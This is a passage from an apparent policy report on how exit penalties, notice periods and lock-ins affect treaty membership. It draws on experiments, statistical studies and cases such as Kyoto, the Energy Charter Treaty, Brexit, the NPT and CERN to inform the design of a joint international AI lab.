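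The experiment tested each combination of rules in only one session of 24 students, who were repeatedly reshuffled into new groups. An unusually cooperative start could therefore have affected all later rounds of that session. Still, the result fits the theoretical point that a fine restrains members only if leaving would be worse for them than paying it.

### Leaving as a threat

In other circumstances the freedom to leave can discourage free-riding. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, compared the right to decline a project with the right to abandon it. Students in Nottingham played once, in pairs. Each had 20 tokens, and a token was worth 3 points to a player who kept it, or 2 points to each player if contributed. Players would earn 60 points each if both kept all their tokens, and 80 each if both contributed them all.

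In the entry version, each player could refuse to play before anyone contributed. In the exit version, each player saw the other's contribution and could then cancel the project. If either player refused or cancelled, both received 61 points.

Players contributed 22 percent of their tokens whether or not they had the right to refuse to play. When the experimenters raised the payment for refusing from 61 to 70 points, half the players refused, but those who played contributed no more than before. With the right to cancel, contributions rose to 47 percent. The threat to cancel was credible, since players who had contributed more than their partner cancelled 80 percent of the time.

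Cancelling also meant losing the gains from cooperation. At least one player cancelled in 76 percent of pairs, so most of the extra contributions never took effect. The average player earned about 64 points without any right to leave. With the right to cancel, the average would have been only about 65 even if every pair that went ahead had contributed everything. Players could also contribute with little risk, since anyone who met a free rider could cancel and collect 61 points. Part of the increase in contributions may come from this safety rather than from fear of the partner's reaction.

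In this experiment, one player's exit ended the project for both players, whereas most treaties continue when a member leaves. Nosenzo and Tufano note that their results do not apply to goods that no one can be prevented from using, such as clean air. The results are more relevant to a lab with one indispensable supplier, whose departure could end the project for everyone.

### Deposits and promises that players cannot take back

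Several experimenters have studied penalties that members agree to in advance. Dannenberg and colleagues suggested that each player could deposit enough money to cover the minimum contribution they proposed. Players would get back anything above the agreed minimum at once and recover the rest by contributing. Cherry and McEvoy tested a similar scheme in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2013). Players paid a deposit when they joined and got it back if they kept their promise. If too few joined, everyone got their deposit back and played an ordinary public goods game.

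With deposits, groups achieved nearly the best possible outcome when the agreement required everyone to join. When it required only some players to join, deposits were much less effective and sometimes made outcomes worse. A later experiment, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), found that deposits could still work well when players were uncertain how much the public good would be worth.

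This experiment is the closest laboratory counterpart to a stake that a state forfeits when it leaves a joint AI lab. It supports the idea that people will put up money to make their promises credible if everyone else does the same. But players lost their deposits for failing to contribute, and none faced a hardship that turned a good-faith promise into a bad bargain.

Another experiment is closer to a lock-in period. The Paris Agreement on climate change expects each country's new pledge to go further than its last. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) studied a simple version of this rule in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, where players could never contribute less than in the previous round. Groups of four played five rounds at a time. The experimenters measured cooperation on a scale where 0 is the best choice for a selfish player and 100 is the best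 for the group.

Players who could not go back started about 34 points lower than unrestricted players. They contributed more as the rounds went on and overtook the unrestricted players by the fifth, but not by enough to make up for the slow start. Over all rounds, cooperation averaged 24.5 with the restriction and about 38 without it. When each group also set a binding minimum by taking its members' lowest proposal, cooperation rose to 49. A minimum that players were free to ignore made no reliable difference.

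The players had to take part, so the experiment does not show whether fewer people would join an agreement that is hard to leave. It does suggest that a heavy exit penalty could reduce depth. A joint lab might attract as many member states as its founders had hoped, but those states might promise fewer chips and engineers at first because they could not take the promise back.

### From students to states

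Experiments are useful mainly because the experimenter assigns the rules at random. A treaty with a strict exit clause may have few members because of the clause, or because it covers a subject on which states distrust each other. In a laboratory, similar groups play under different rules, so differences in their behaviour can show the effect of the rules.

It is harder to know whether states would behave the same way. Most of the players were students, who earned about €11 in Magdeburg and £9 in Nottingham. They were usually anonymous and in most cases could not talk to each other. Governments differ far more in what they can contribute. They also have advisers, long relationships and years to negotiate, so they should be less likely to miss a small gain from joining or misjudge an expected fine. Resentment of free riders may carry over to states better than these mistakes do, since politicians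 have to explain to voters why their country is paying and another is not.

None of these experiments varies the penalty for leaving. In the Brescia experiment players could leave without penalty, and in the Nottingham experiment leaving ended the project for everyone. The deposit experiments penalized players for breaking promises, and players in the experiment on irreversible contributions could not leave. The experiments therefore provide some evidence on parts of the argument, such as whether people join modest coalitions or respond to threats, but they don't test whether harsher exit terms reduce membership.

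Such a test would not be hard to design. Each group would learn its exit penalty before its members decided whether to join. The penalty would be zero for some groups, moderate for others and very high for the rest. After a few rounds, some players would draw a hardship that made membership costly, and any member could leave with a share of what the group had built. If the theory is right, a moderate penalty should attract more members than no penalty when the main danger is that partners will leave with their share, and fewer when the main danger is hardship.

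## Statistical studies of treaty design and membership

Hundreds of treaties differ in their depth, exit terms and membership, and the governments that signed them had far more at stake than a student playing for €11 in a laboratory experiment. But negotiators choose the terms with the likely members in mind, so the effect of any one term is harder to isolate than in an experiment.

### Depth and membership

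Bernauer and colleagues counted the states that had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006. Any country could join these treaties, so a low count does not mean that few countries were eligible. They read the texts and recorded whether each treaty had certain features, such as numerical targets or a procedure for settling disputes. They estimated how much each feature changed the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's subject and how many years it had been open.

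| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not significant) |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

The estimate for targets supports a trade-off between depth and breadth, but the estimates for monitoring and enforcement do not. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that states do not seem to stay away from treaties with monitoring or enforcement. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for enforcement runs from a 22 percent decrease in ratifications to a 44 percent increase, so enforcement might deter states almost as much as targets do.

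The yes-or-no coding also treats very different treaties as the same. The Kyoto and Montreal Protocols have identical entries for every feature, and the model predicts 145 ratifications for Montreal and 64 for Kyoto only because Montreal had been open for ten years longer. But Montreal restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and Kyoto had no such sanction. Bernauer and colleagues admit they can't rule out that most enforcement provisions in their sample exist only on paper.

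In their model, enforcement also has the same proportional effect in every treaty. A penalty for missing a target should worry a government most when the target is hard to meet, so an average over easy and demanding treaties could hide a deterrent effect in the demanding ones.

The estimated effect of assistance to developing countries is too large to take literally. Without such assistance, the model would predict about nine ratifications of Kyoto instead of 64. Negotiators tend to offer aid when they need poor countries to join, so some of the causation probably runs the other way. Assistance could still plausibly increase ratification, because the Montreal Protocol has a fund that pays developing countries to phase out the chemicals it controls.

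Depth and enforcement also tend to occur together. Downs later reported a correlation of 0.74 between them, so one statistically accounts for a little over half of the variation in the other. This fits the argument that deeper agreements need stronger penalties, but it makes the separate effects of depth and enforcement on membership hard to estimate, because either could explain why a deep, strictly enforced treaty has few members.

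The world trade system became deeper even as it grew from 23 members to more than 160. This doesn't settle whether a larger membership makes a regime less effective, the question raised in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, because nobody knows how deep the system would have become with fewer members. Access to members' markets is also a club good that becomes more valuable as membership grows, which gives countries outside the system much more reason to join.

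### Notice periods

Few researchers have estimated how exit terms affect membership. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger did so for 619 environmental agreements in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (2020). About 34 percent of the agreements require exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter require less, and 36 percent specify no notice period. Only about a dozen, or 2 percent, require more than twelve months.

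The researchers treated each signature as a link between a state and an agreement and modelled how these links form over time. This let them account for states' tendency to sign agreements that already have many members. The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds that a state would join. A number above 1 means the feature made joining more likely.

| Feature of the agreement | Signing, 2004–2014 | Ratifying, 2004–2014 | Signing, 1994–2004 |
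|---|---|---|---|
| Notice over 12 months, compared with exactly 12 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Notice under 12 months, compared with exactly 12 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Sanctions, suspension or loss of membership | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| One step up a four-level scale of flexibility | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| One step up a four-level scale of obligations | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

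The main result is the 10.7 in the first row. A state with a 1 percent chance of signing an agreement that requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal would have about a 10 percent chance of signing one that requires longer notice. This fits the theory that states value a long warning before a partner leaves more than they mind having to give the same warning themselves.

But the effect is much smaller for ratification, the step that makes a state a member. In the earlier decade, long notice instead reduces the odds of signing by about 98 percent. Peacock and colleagues infer that the effect changed over time. There are only a dozen or so such agreements, however, so both numbers seem more likely to reflect peculiarities of a few treaties. Neither number is a sound basis for choosing a joint lab's notice period.

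Peacock and colleagues' results for depth and enforcement also differ from those of Bernauer and colleagues, who found that targets deter states but found no clear effect of enforcement. This is partly because the two studies use different definitions. Peacock and colleagues count only sanctions, suspension and loss of membership as hard enforcement, which is closer to a real penalty. Their scale of obligations covers many kinds of environmental duty, whereas Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had numerical targets.

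A more consistent result is that states tended to sign agreements with notice periods they had accepted before. A state that had signed four agreements with a particular notice period had about twice the odds of signing another with the same period as a state that had signed one. The association was in the same direction in both decades and for ratification. Peacock and colleagues suggest that this is because the same officials advise their governments on many treaties and prefer clauses they know.

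Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) examines which agreements have long notice periods. In a sample of 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, longer notice tended to accompany enforcement problems, in which members are tempted to break the agreement. Agreements with long notice therefore differ from the others in ways that could affect membership directly.

### Who wants easy exit and who wants a lock-in

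Daßler and colleagues tested their theory that an exit clause insures weak states against being outvoted. They examined the founding documents of 264 international organisations created up to 2014.

| Voting rule | Organisations | Share with an exit clause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote per state | 122 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 77% |

Exit clauses are most common where votes are weighted, as the theory predicts, since weighting usually favours powerful states. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for subject, size and differences between members, although missing data reduced the sample to 171. In that analysis, an organisation that decided unanimously had a 40 percent chance of having an exit clause, compared with almost 70 percent for one that did not. The chance exceeded 90 percent where members were most unequal in power and could outvote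 each other.

Founders choose voting rules and exit clauses at the same time, so Daßler and colleagues do not claim that the rules cause the clauses. The pattern also doesn't show that any state would have refused to join without an exit clause. Bernauer and colleagues found no clear sign that unanimous voting attracts more states to environmental treaties. This may count against the insurance theory, or easy exit may have made up for the lack of a veto in the other treaties.

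Recording only whether a clause exists also leaves out how harsh it is. Under the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a state must normally give a year's notice before leaving, and leaving does not free it from cases already under way. But a state that has been outvoted on an amendment can leave immediately. A joint lab could likewise let members leave immediately if they are outvoted on a change to its terms, so that a heavy exit penalty can't be used to exploit weak members.

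Koremenos's random sample of agreements submitted to the United Nations covers many subjects, so it is hard to use it to explain why exit terms vary between treaties on the same subject. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) covers only investment treaties, in which states promise to protect each other's investors. It codes 2,536 of them and calculates how long each would bind a state that tried to leave the day after ratifying it, counting any initial term, the notice period and the years for which existing investments stay protected after the exit.

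The commitments range from six months to 51 years. 3 percent of the treaties let a state leave at any time. Another 35 percent let a state give notice only during a limited window, and a state that misses it has to wait for the next one. Under the treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg Economic Union, the wait is another twenty years.

Huikuri and Shim argue that the country exporting capital usually has more influence over the treaty's terms. That country wants to bind the other government, but the treaty binds both equally, which is a particular worry for a democracy whose next government may want different policies. They therefore expected capital-exporting democracies to demand long commitments mainly from autocracies, whose promises to investors are less reliable.

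The regression, which covers 1,287 treaties, supports this. For an exporter at the top of the ten-point democracy scale, the estimated commitment is about 2.7 years longer with a partner at the bottom of the scale than with one at the top, a modest difference given how much commitments vary. For autocratic exporters, commitment length did not clearly vary with the partner's level of democracy. Commitments were about three months shorter for each earlier investor claim against either state, which suggests that governments want an easier exit once they have experienced the costs of a treaty.

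Each treaty has only two members, so the study can't show how a lock-in affects breadth. It suggests that whether a country accepts a lock-in depends on its bargaining power, since countries competing for foreign capital signed terms that others had largely written. A government that badly needed a joint lab's models might accept a long lock-in for the same reason, but the only supplier of the lab's chip-making equipment could refuse one.

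### Which states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) records 387 withdrawals by states from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The researchers found most of them through news reports, so they may have missed quiet departures from obscure organisations.

States were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or if their power was declining. Populist and nationalist governments were not consistently more likely to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a last attempt to bargain for change. A declining state has reason to threaten to leave early, while its departure would still matter to the other members. About 90 percent of threats to withdraw are not carried out, and about half of the states that do leave later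 return.

If they are right, an exit penalty affects negotiations inside an organisation as well as the number of departures, because it makes threats to leave less credible. How often states return also matters for the form of the penalty, since a state that had permanently lost its share of a joint lab would have less reason to come back than one that had lost access only while it was away.

Tough enforcement does not seem to make members leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested this in several ways and found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals. Daßler and colleagues cite earlier work by the same two researchers, which found that exit clauses generally did not make exit more likely. But these results cover only states that had already joined. A government that feared tough enforcement may never have joined, and so could not be counted among the withdrawals.

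A departure seldom ends an organisation. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas were sceptical of a general link between the two, though their 2026 brief reports that the risk of an organisation's death rises when a founding member leaves. They also find that one country's exit does not usually set off others. Clusters of withdrawals tend to come from geopolitical turmoil, or from one country leaving several organisations at once. This is somewhat reassuring for a joint lab, but all its first members would be founders, and it would depend more heavily on one or two of them than most organisations do.

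Leaving a treaty can harm a government even when the treaty sets no penalty. Huikuri and Shim cite research by Schmidt (2023) indicating that a withdrawal can hinder the ratification of other agreements. They also cite evidence that foreign investors reduce or redirect their investment after a government ends an investment treaty. When France left NATO's status of forces agreement in 1966, its allies reacted angrily and tried to punish it, even though they had known of its plans. Any penalty written into a treaty may therefore be only a small part of what a government expects to lose by leaving, particularly if its partners are also its main allies.

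Long commitments do not prevent all departures. Between 1995 and 2021, governments unilaterally terminated 176 investment treaties, and India, Ecuador and Indonesia accounted for 121 of them.

### Why harsh terms can look harmless

Downs and colleagues' objection to high rates of compliance applies to membership too. Suppose negotiators are drafting ten treaties, each open to ten states. For five of the treaties, all ten states would sign with or without a heavy exit penalty. For the other five, the states fear hardship, and only four states would sign each treaty if it contained the penalty.

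Negotiators who know this will write the penalty only into the first five treaties. All ten treaties then have ten members, and a researcher comparing them finds that the penalty has no effect. If the negotiators had written it into every treaty, average membership would have fallen from ten to seven. This fall doesn't appear in the data because the negotiators left the penalty out of the treaties where it would have reduced membership. Some drafts might also have collapsed during the talks, and those would be missing from the data.

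The error can also go in the other direction. Suppose states are strongly tempted to cheat on some subject, and a treaty on it would attract six members without an exit penalty but eight with one, because the penalty reassures states about their partners. If the negotiators include the penalty, a researcher who compares this treaty with one on an easier subject that has ten members and no penalty will conclude that the penalty drove two states away, when it actually brought two in. Koremenos and Nau found a link between long notice periods and enforcement problems, so this error may well occur in studies of real treaties.

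Bernauer and colleagues argue that the first problem cannot be severe. If negotiators wrote only treaties that suited nearly everyone, membership would hardly vary, but in their sample it ranges from one ratification to 180. This variation shows that negotiators don't always seek or achieve broad membership, but they may still consider how states will react when they choose the terms. The researchers accept that they probably underestimated how much specific targets deter states from joining, and perhaps how much monitoring and enforcement do too.

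To remove the bias, they would have needed a separate source of variation for each of eight design features, one that influenced what negotiators wrote without affecting ratification in any other way. They thought it would be extremely hard to find one such source and impossible to find eight.

Huikuri and Shim tried to correct for studying only signed treaties. They first estimated how likely each pair of countries was to sign a treaty in a given year, using almost 176,000 observations. Their estimate relied partly on the size of the exporter's economy combined with the number of treaties the importer's neighbours had recently signed. They assumed that a government feels pressure to sign when its neighbours do, but that this pressure doesn't affect the length of the commitment.

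They then used the estimated likelihood of signing to adjust their results. The adjustment was not statistically significant, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a serious bias. It improves the estimate of how long states commit themselves when they sign, but doesn't show how many more would have signed if the commitment had been shorter, which is the question that matters here.

If officials copy notice periods from older treaties largely out of habit, some of the variation in those periods is unrelated to which states were likely to join. Researchers could treat that variation as nearly random, but they would still have to separate the effect of a longer notice period from the appeal of a familiar clause.

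### From longer notice to a heavy penalty

States lose little by leaving most of these treaties, which limits the studies in a way that better methods would not fix. Peacock and colleagues note that signing a treaty with 24 months' notice is little more of a burden to a state than signing one with 12. A joint lab that kept a departing member's deposit and its share of the data centres would impose a far larger loss, and none of these researchers had a sample of treaties with large exit payments.

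An exit penalty that attracts states when it is mild may repel them when it is heavy. Even a reliable estimate of the effect of a mild penalty, such as a notice period, would therefore not show at what point raising the penalty starts to reduce membership.

The investment treaties come closest to imposing a heavy exit penalty. A government that leaves one can still face claims from existing investors for years, and such claims have sometimes reached billions of dollars. Thousands of these treaties exist, but they may not show that states will knowingly accept severe exit terms, because Huikuri and Shim note that many governments did not fully understand the treaties until investors began bringing claims against them. The founders of a joint lab could not count on the same inattention, since a large exit payment would be written into the treaty and every finance ministry would see it before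 signing.

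## Cases: treaties and research facilities with easy and hard exit

Individual treaties can show what the statistics leave out, such as what a government objected to before it joined and what it paid when it left. They can also help separate the effect of exit terms on which states join from their effect on when or how members leave.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol's binding emissions limits applied to 37 industrialised countries and the European Community from 2008 to 2012. Nearly every country belongs to the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to achieve it. Kyoto therefore looks deeper but narrower than Paris.

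The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement have almost identical exit terms. Under Article 27 of Kyoto and Article 28 of Paris, a state can give notice only after the treaty has been in force for it for three years, and it leaves a year later. Neither treaty makes a state pay to leave. Exit terms therefore can't explain why so many more countries accepted commitments under Paris. The more likely reasons are that Paris demands less and that Kyoto's negotiators exempted developing countries from the limits. The two treaties show that breadth can change a great deal while exit terms stay the same, though Harstad warns that two climate agreements are too few to learn much from.

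The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 to oppose any protocol that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and its resolution did not mention exit.

Canada is the only country that has left the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they had risen well above that level. A country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period. Canada avoided this by giving notice in December 2011 and leaving on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended. Its environment minister put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion, whereas the treaty set no penalty for leaving. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take on new targets after 2012, which they could do without leaving the protocol.

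The Paris terms had a more visible effect on the first American withdrawal. President Trump announced it in June 2017, but the agreement had taken effect only in November 2016, so the United States could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won. Biden rejoined on taking office, and the country was outside the agreement for 107 days. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit clause reduced the withdrawal's real impact.

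This is true of American membership but less so of American policy. Trump said in 2017 that the United States would immediately stop carrying out its pledge, and it also stopped paying into the UN's Green Climate Fund. The lock-in kept membership available to a later government that wanted it, but it did not make Trump's government contribute.

The second withdrawal was faster. A new lock-in, which began when the United States rejoined in February 2021, ended in February 2024, so Trump could give notice soon after returning to office in January 2025. The country left on 27 January 2026, with three years of the presidential term remaining. The same clause had delayed the first exit by more than three years but the second by only one, so how much a lock-in achieves depends partly on when elections fall.

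### The Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in energy. A member can give notice of withdrawal after five years and leaves a year later, but it must keep protecting existing investments for another twenty years. About fifty states joined anyway. Western European governments mostly expected their own companies to bring claims against the former communist countries, so they probably thought the long commitment would mainly burden those countries.

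Italy left the treaty in January 2016. In 2017 a British oil company, Rockhopper, brought a claim against Italy for refusing to let it drill near the coast, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. An annulment committee set the award aside in 2025, but by then Italy had spent eight years defending itself under a treaty it had left.

Despite this risk, France, Germany and Poland also left in December 2023, and Britain and the European Union followed in 2025. They objected mainly that the treaty protected fossil fuel investments and could make climate policy more expensive.

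The twenty-year rule does little to deter a government that expects to leave eventually, because waiting does not shorten the twenty years. If the government stays for another five years, the protection ends five years later and also covers whatever investors build in the meantime. A payment that shrank with each year of membership would instead give the government a reason to delay leaving.

States that leave together may also be able to cancel part of the penalty. In 2024 the European Union and 26 of its members declared that the treaty's protections, including the twenty-year rule, did not apply between them. Some tribunals may reject this, but the members of a joint lab could try something similar if several left at once and owed the penalty to each other.

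Russia faced the twenty-year rule without ever becoming a full member. It signed in 1994 and applied the treaty provisionally until 2009, when it announced that it would not ratify. Investments from the provisional period kept their protection. In 2014 a tribunal found that provisional application had bound Russia to the treaty and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Signing a treaty and postponing ratification is therefore not always a safe way for a government to try out membership.

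### Article 50 of the EU treaty

The European Union had no exit clause until Article 50 took effect in December 2009. A convention of politicians and officials, including delegates from the mostly eastern European countries about to join, drafted it in 2002 and 2003. In separate research, Huysmans linked the clause to fears in these countries that the older members would later impose unwelcome policies on them. If he is right, Article 50 is a real example of an exit right that serves as insurance for weak states.

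Huysmans and Crombez quote the Irish minister Dick Roche, who reminded delegates at the convention that the Soviet constitution had also contained a right to leave, but a republic that used it would have faced tanks. John Kerr, the British diplomat who drafted the clause, later said he had expected only a dictator to use it.

The timing also makes it hard to argue that the clause attracted new members. Ten countries joined in 2004 and two more in 2007, all before it took effect. Some may have expected to get it later, but they were willing to join without it.

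Under Article 50, a member leaves when a withdrawal agreement takes effect, or two years after giving notice if there is no agreement, unless every government accepts an extension. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020 after three extensions. The European Commission wanted Britain to pay its share of spending it had approved as a member. Huysmans and Crombez cite the British argument that, in strict law, it could leave without paying anything. Britain eventually accepted a settlement that its government estimated at £35 to £39 billion.

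Most of this money was for earlier commitments, so it was closer to a debt than an exit penalty. The larger threat was losing access to the European market. The two-year deadline made that threat stronger, because Britain would have lost its access all at once if there was no agreement by then.

A treaty can also restrict exit by requiring strong domestic support for leaving. Huysmans and Crombez describe two small federations with such rules. Montenegro could leave its union with Serbia after three years if at least 55 percent of voters agreed, and it left in 2006, soon after that period ended. Nevis can leave its federation with Saint Kitts only with a two-thirds majority. It stayed after a 1998 vote because only 62 percent chose to leave. A joint lab could require a similar majority in a departing member's parliament. This would prevent a government with narrow support from leaving in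 a hurry, without taking money from a country in trouble.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, a deep commitment for any country able to build them. Leaving is formally easy. Under Article X, a member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council and, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, state the extraordinary events behind its decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a very similar clause with 90 days' notice, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

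Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived that notice and said that one more day was enough. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

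The treaty imposes no exit penalty, but a country that leaves it is almost announcing a weapons programme, and other governments will react. A short notice period would probably not protect a joint lab as well, because a member could leave for many harmless reasons, such as a budget cut, so its departure would reveal much less about its intentions.

The treaty also provides some of the best evidence that the length of a commitment can affect who is willing to join. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 would have bound members indefinitely, and Italy, West Germany and Switzerland objected. The Swiss government thought it could hardly accept a permanent commitment in a field changing as quickly and unpredictably as nuclear science. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty. All three countries joined. Helfer, citing research by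 Koremenos, notes that the members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

We can't know whether the three would have stayed out under the original draft, but their membership mattered because they had the industry to build nuclear weapons. They objected to being locked in, and the 25-year term let them test the arrangement before deciding whether to make it permanent. Governments might object to a permanent commitment to an AI lab for the same reason.

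### American withdrawals since 2025

The United States has recently left several organisations that have different exit terms. The World Health Organization's constitution has no exit clause, but when Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current year. The other members accepted this condition. The United States gave notice in January 2025, and a year later it declared its withdrawal complete without having paid about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025.

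Congress itself had set both conditions for withdrawal, which were to give notice and to pay what the country owed. The government observed the notice period but did not pay, and the organisation had no practical way to collect. A joint lab would have the same problem with a great power unless it already held a deposit from that country.

The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, at the end of 1984, returned in 2003, left again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023. In July 2025 it announced a third departure, which takes effect at the end of December 2026 because UNESCO's constitution delays each exit until the end of the year after notice. The country had stopped paying its dues in 2011, when the other members admitted Palestine, and it owed about $600 million by its return in 2023. UNESCO could not collect this debt when the United States left, but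 it could ask for the money when the country wanted to rejoin, and the United States agreed to pay it off gradually as part of its return.

Helfer describes the earlier American departures from UNESCO and the International Labour Organization as attempts to gain leverage. The United States withdrew its money and support, pressed the other members to change their behaviour, and later rejoined. Its size made this possible, since a small country that stopped paying would have put much less pressure on the others.

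In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Only members of that convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. A later president would have to rejoin the convention before returning to Paris, and American lawyers disagree about whether this would need a new Senate vote. Biden, who did not have to rejoin the convention, returned to Paris within weeks. If a vote is now needed, the penalty for leaving may have grown because of American law rather than anything in the treaty.

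### CERN, ESO and ITER

Shared research facilities are the existing institutions most similar to a joint AI lab, because their members pay for expensive equipment that takes years to build. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) runs telescopes in Chile. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) are building together in France.

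The UK Foreign Office (1960) published the text containing CERN's original exit rule, and the amended version of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) contains the current one. The UK Foreign Office also published the ESO treaty, as *Convention establishing a European Organization for Astronomical Research in the Southern Hemisphere* (2003), and the Official Journal of the European Union (2006) published the ITER Agreement.

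| Facility | When a member can first give notice | Time from notice to exit | What happens to a departing member |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 1953 rule | Seven years after the convention took effect | 3 to 15 months | No share of any surplus if CERN later closes |
| CERN, since 1971 | Same | 12 to 24 months | Same |
| ESO | Ten years after that member joined | 12 to 24 months | No claim on assets or past contributions |
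| ITER | Ten years after the agreement took effect; never for the host | 12 to 24 months | Still owes its share of construction, and of decommissioning if it leaves during operation; keeps its licences |

All three lock members in for a long time, but none charges an extra fee for leaving. A member that leaves loses what it has paid for or still has to pay what it promised.

The starting date of a lock-in can matter as much as its length. CERN's seven-year lock-in began when the convention took effect in September 1954, so it ended for all members in September 1961. Yugoslavia, one of the twelve founders, left that year. Spain joined in January 1961, so it could give notice after nine months. Under ESO's rule, which counts ten years from each member's own entry, Spain would have had to wait until 1971.

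CERN and ESO both require late members to make a special contribution towards past investment, which reduces the advantage of waiting to see whether the project succeeds. According to CERN's *Member states*, the size of this contribution was the only question still open in June 1960, when Spain was about to join.

CERN also has a more flexible lock-in for individual research programmes. Its council can set a minimum period of participation and a limit on spending during that period, and can change either one later only if no participating member objects. A government that joins a programme therefore knows the most it can lose before it is free to leave, which is much easier to accept than an open-ended commitment. A joint lab could set a minimum period and spending limit in the same way for each new data centre or generation of models.

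### Spain at CERN

Spain's departure from CERN is a fairly clear hardship exit. *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023) puts Spain's original dues at about 3 million Swiss francs a year, or 4.2 percent of the budget. CERN reduced them by 50 percent for 1964, 35 percent for 1965 and 20 percent for 1966. Spain then asked for another 35 percent reduction from 1967. The finance committee refused, according to CERN's *Spain quits*, but the council granted 20 percent.

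In the summer of 1968 Spain asked to pay half its CERN dues for the next five years and gave notice of withdrawal in case CERN refused. It later asked CERN to suspend the notice while it looked for a way to stay, but confirmed in June 1969 that it had not found one. Its membership ended retroactively on 31 December 1968. Under the 1971 rule, the same notice would have kept Spain in for another year. CERN's council had recommended the longer notice period in December 1967, so the change was not a reaction to Spain's withdrawal.

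Spain's official reason for leaving CERN was that it could not afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for a new accelerator, according to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982). Aguilar-Benitez adds that Spain had offered El Escorial as the accelerator's site and had not made the shortlist, but suspects that this disappointment was partly an excuse for leaving. A joint AI lab could also find it hard to tell whether a member is leaving because of hardship or resentment, since a government may have both motives.

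CERN's convention did not make Spain pay for leaving, but leaving hurt Spanish physics. Several researchers left the national laboratory in Madrid, and some doctoral students at CERN stayed there or went elsewhere abroad. Only a few people remained in Madrid to analyse CERN's data, with help from colleagues in Geneva.

When Spain rejoined CERN in 1983, it paid between 30 and 83 percent of its normal dues during a six-year transition. This discount may have encouraged Spain to return, but a state that expects a discount for rejoining also has less to fear from leaving.

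When Spain had financial trouble again, it paid late, first in 1992 and 1993 and then in 2011 and 2012. In November 2012 CERN's director-general said Spain owed 137 million Swiss francs, about €110 million. Spain remained a member both times, so a count of departures would miss these episodes.

A CERN member state that owes more than its dues for the current and previous years loses its vote, but two thirds of the members can restore it if the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control. They can also reduce a member's dues in special circumstances. The penalty for not paying therefore depends on how the other members judge the state's reason. Reasons for not paying are easier to judge than reasons for leaving, because the state is still a member and can show the others its budget.

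CERN has grown from twelve members to 25, according to LHC Closer's *CERN in short*. Its seven-year lock-in did not prevent this growth, but most of the new members joined after it had expired and so never faced it.

### Harder exit at ITER

ITER has the hardest exit terms of the three, although it began with easy ones. The members signed in November 2006 and applied the agreement provisionally until all seven had ratified it. Until then, any member could leave on 120 days' notice. The ten-year lock-in began when the agreement took full effect in October 2007, so the members had several months to start working together before they were committed.

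The United States accepted these terms even though it had left the project during the design phase in the late 1990s, before returning in 2003. During the lock-in, Senate appropriators proposed several times to stop funding ITER. Congress continued to pay, though sometimes less than the project had planned for. The lock-in may have helped keep the United States in the project, but it did not guarantee U.S. funding.

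No member has left ITER, even though the project is many years late and far over budget. Leaving during construction would save a member relatively little, because it would still owe its share of the construction cost. It would also keep its licences to use ITER's technology. Members wrote the licence rule into the agreement to protect their investment, but under a similar rule, a state that left a joint AI lab would keep the right to use everything the lab had made by then.

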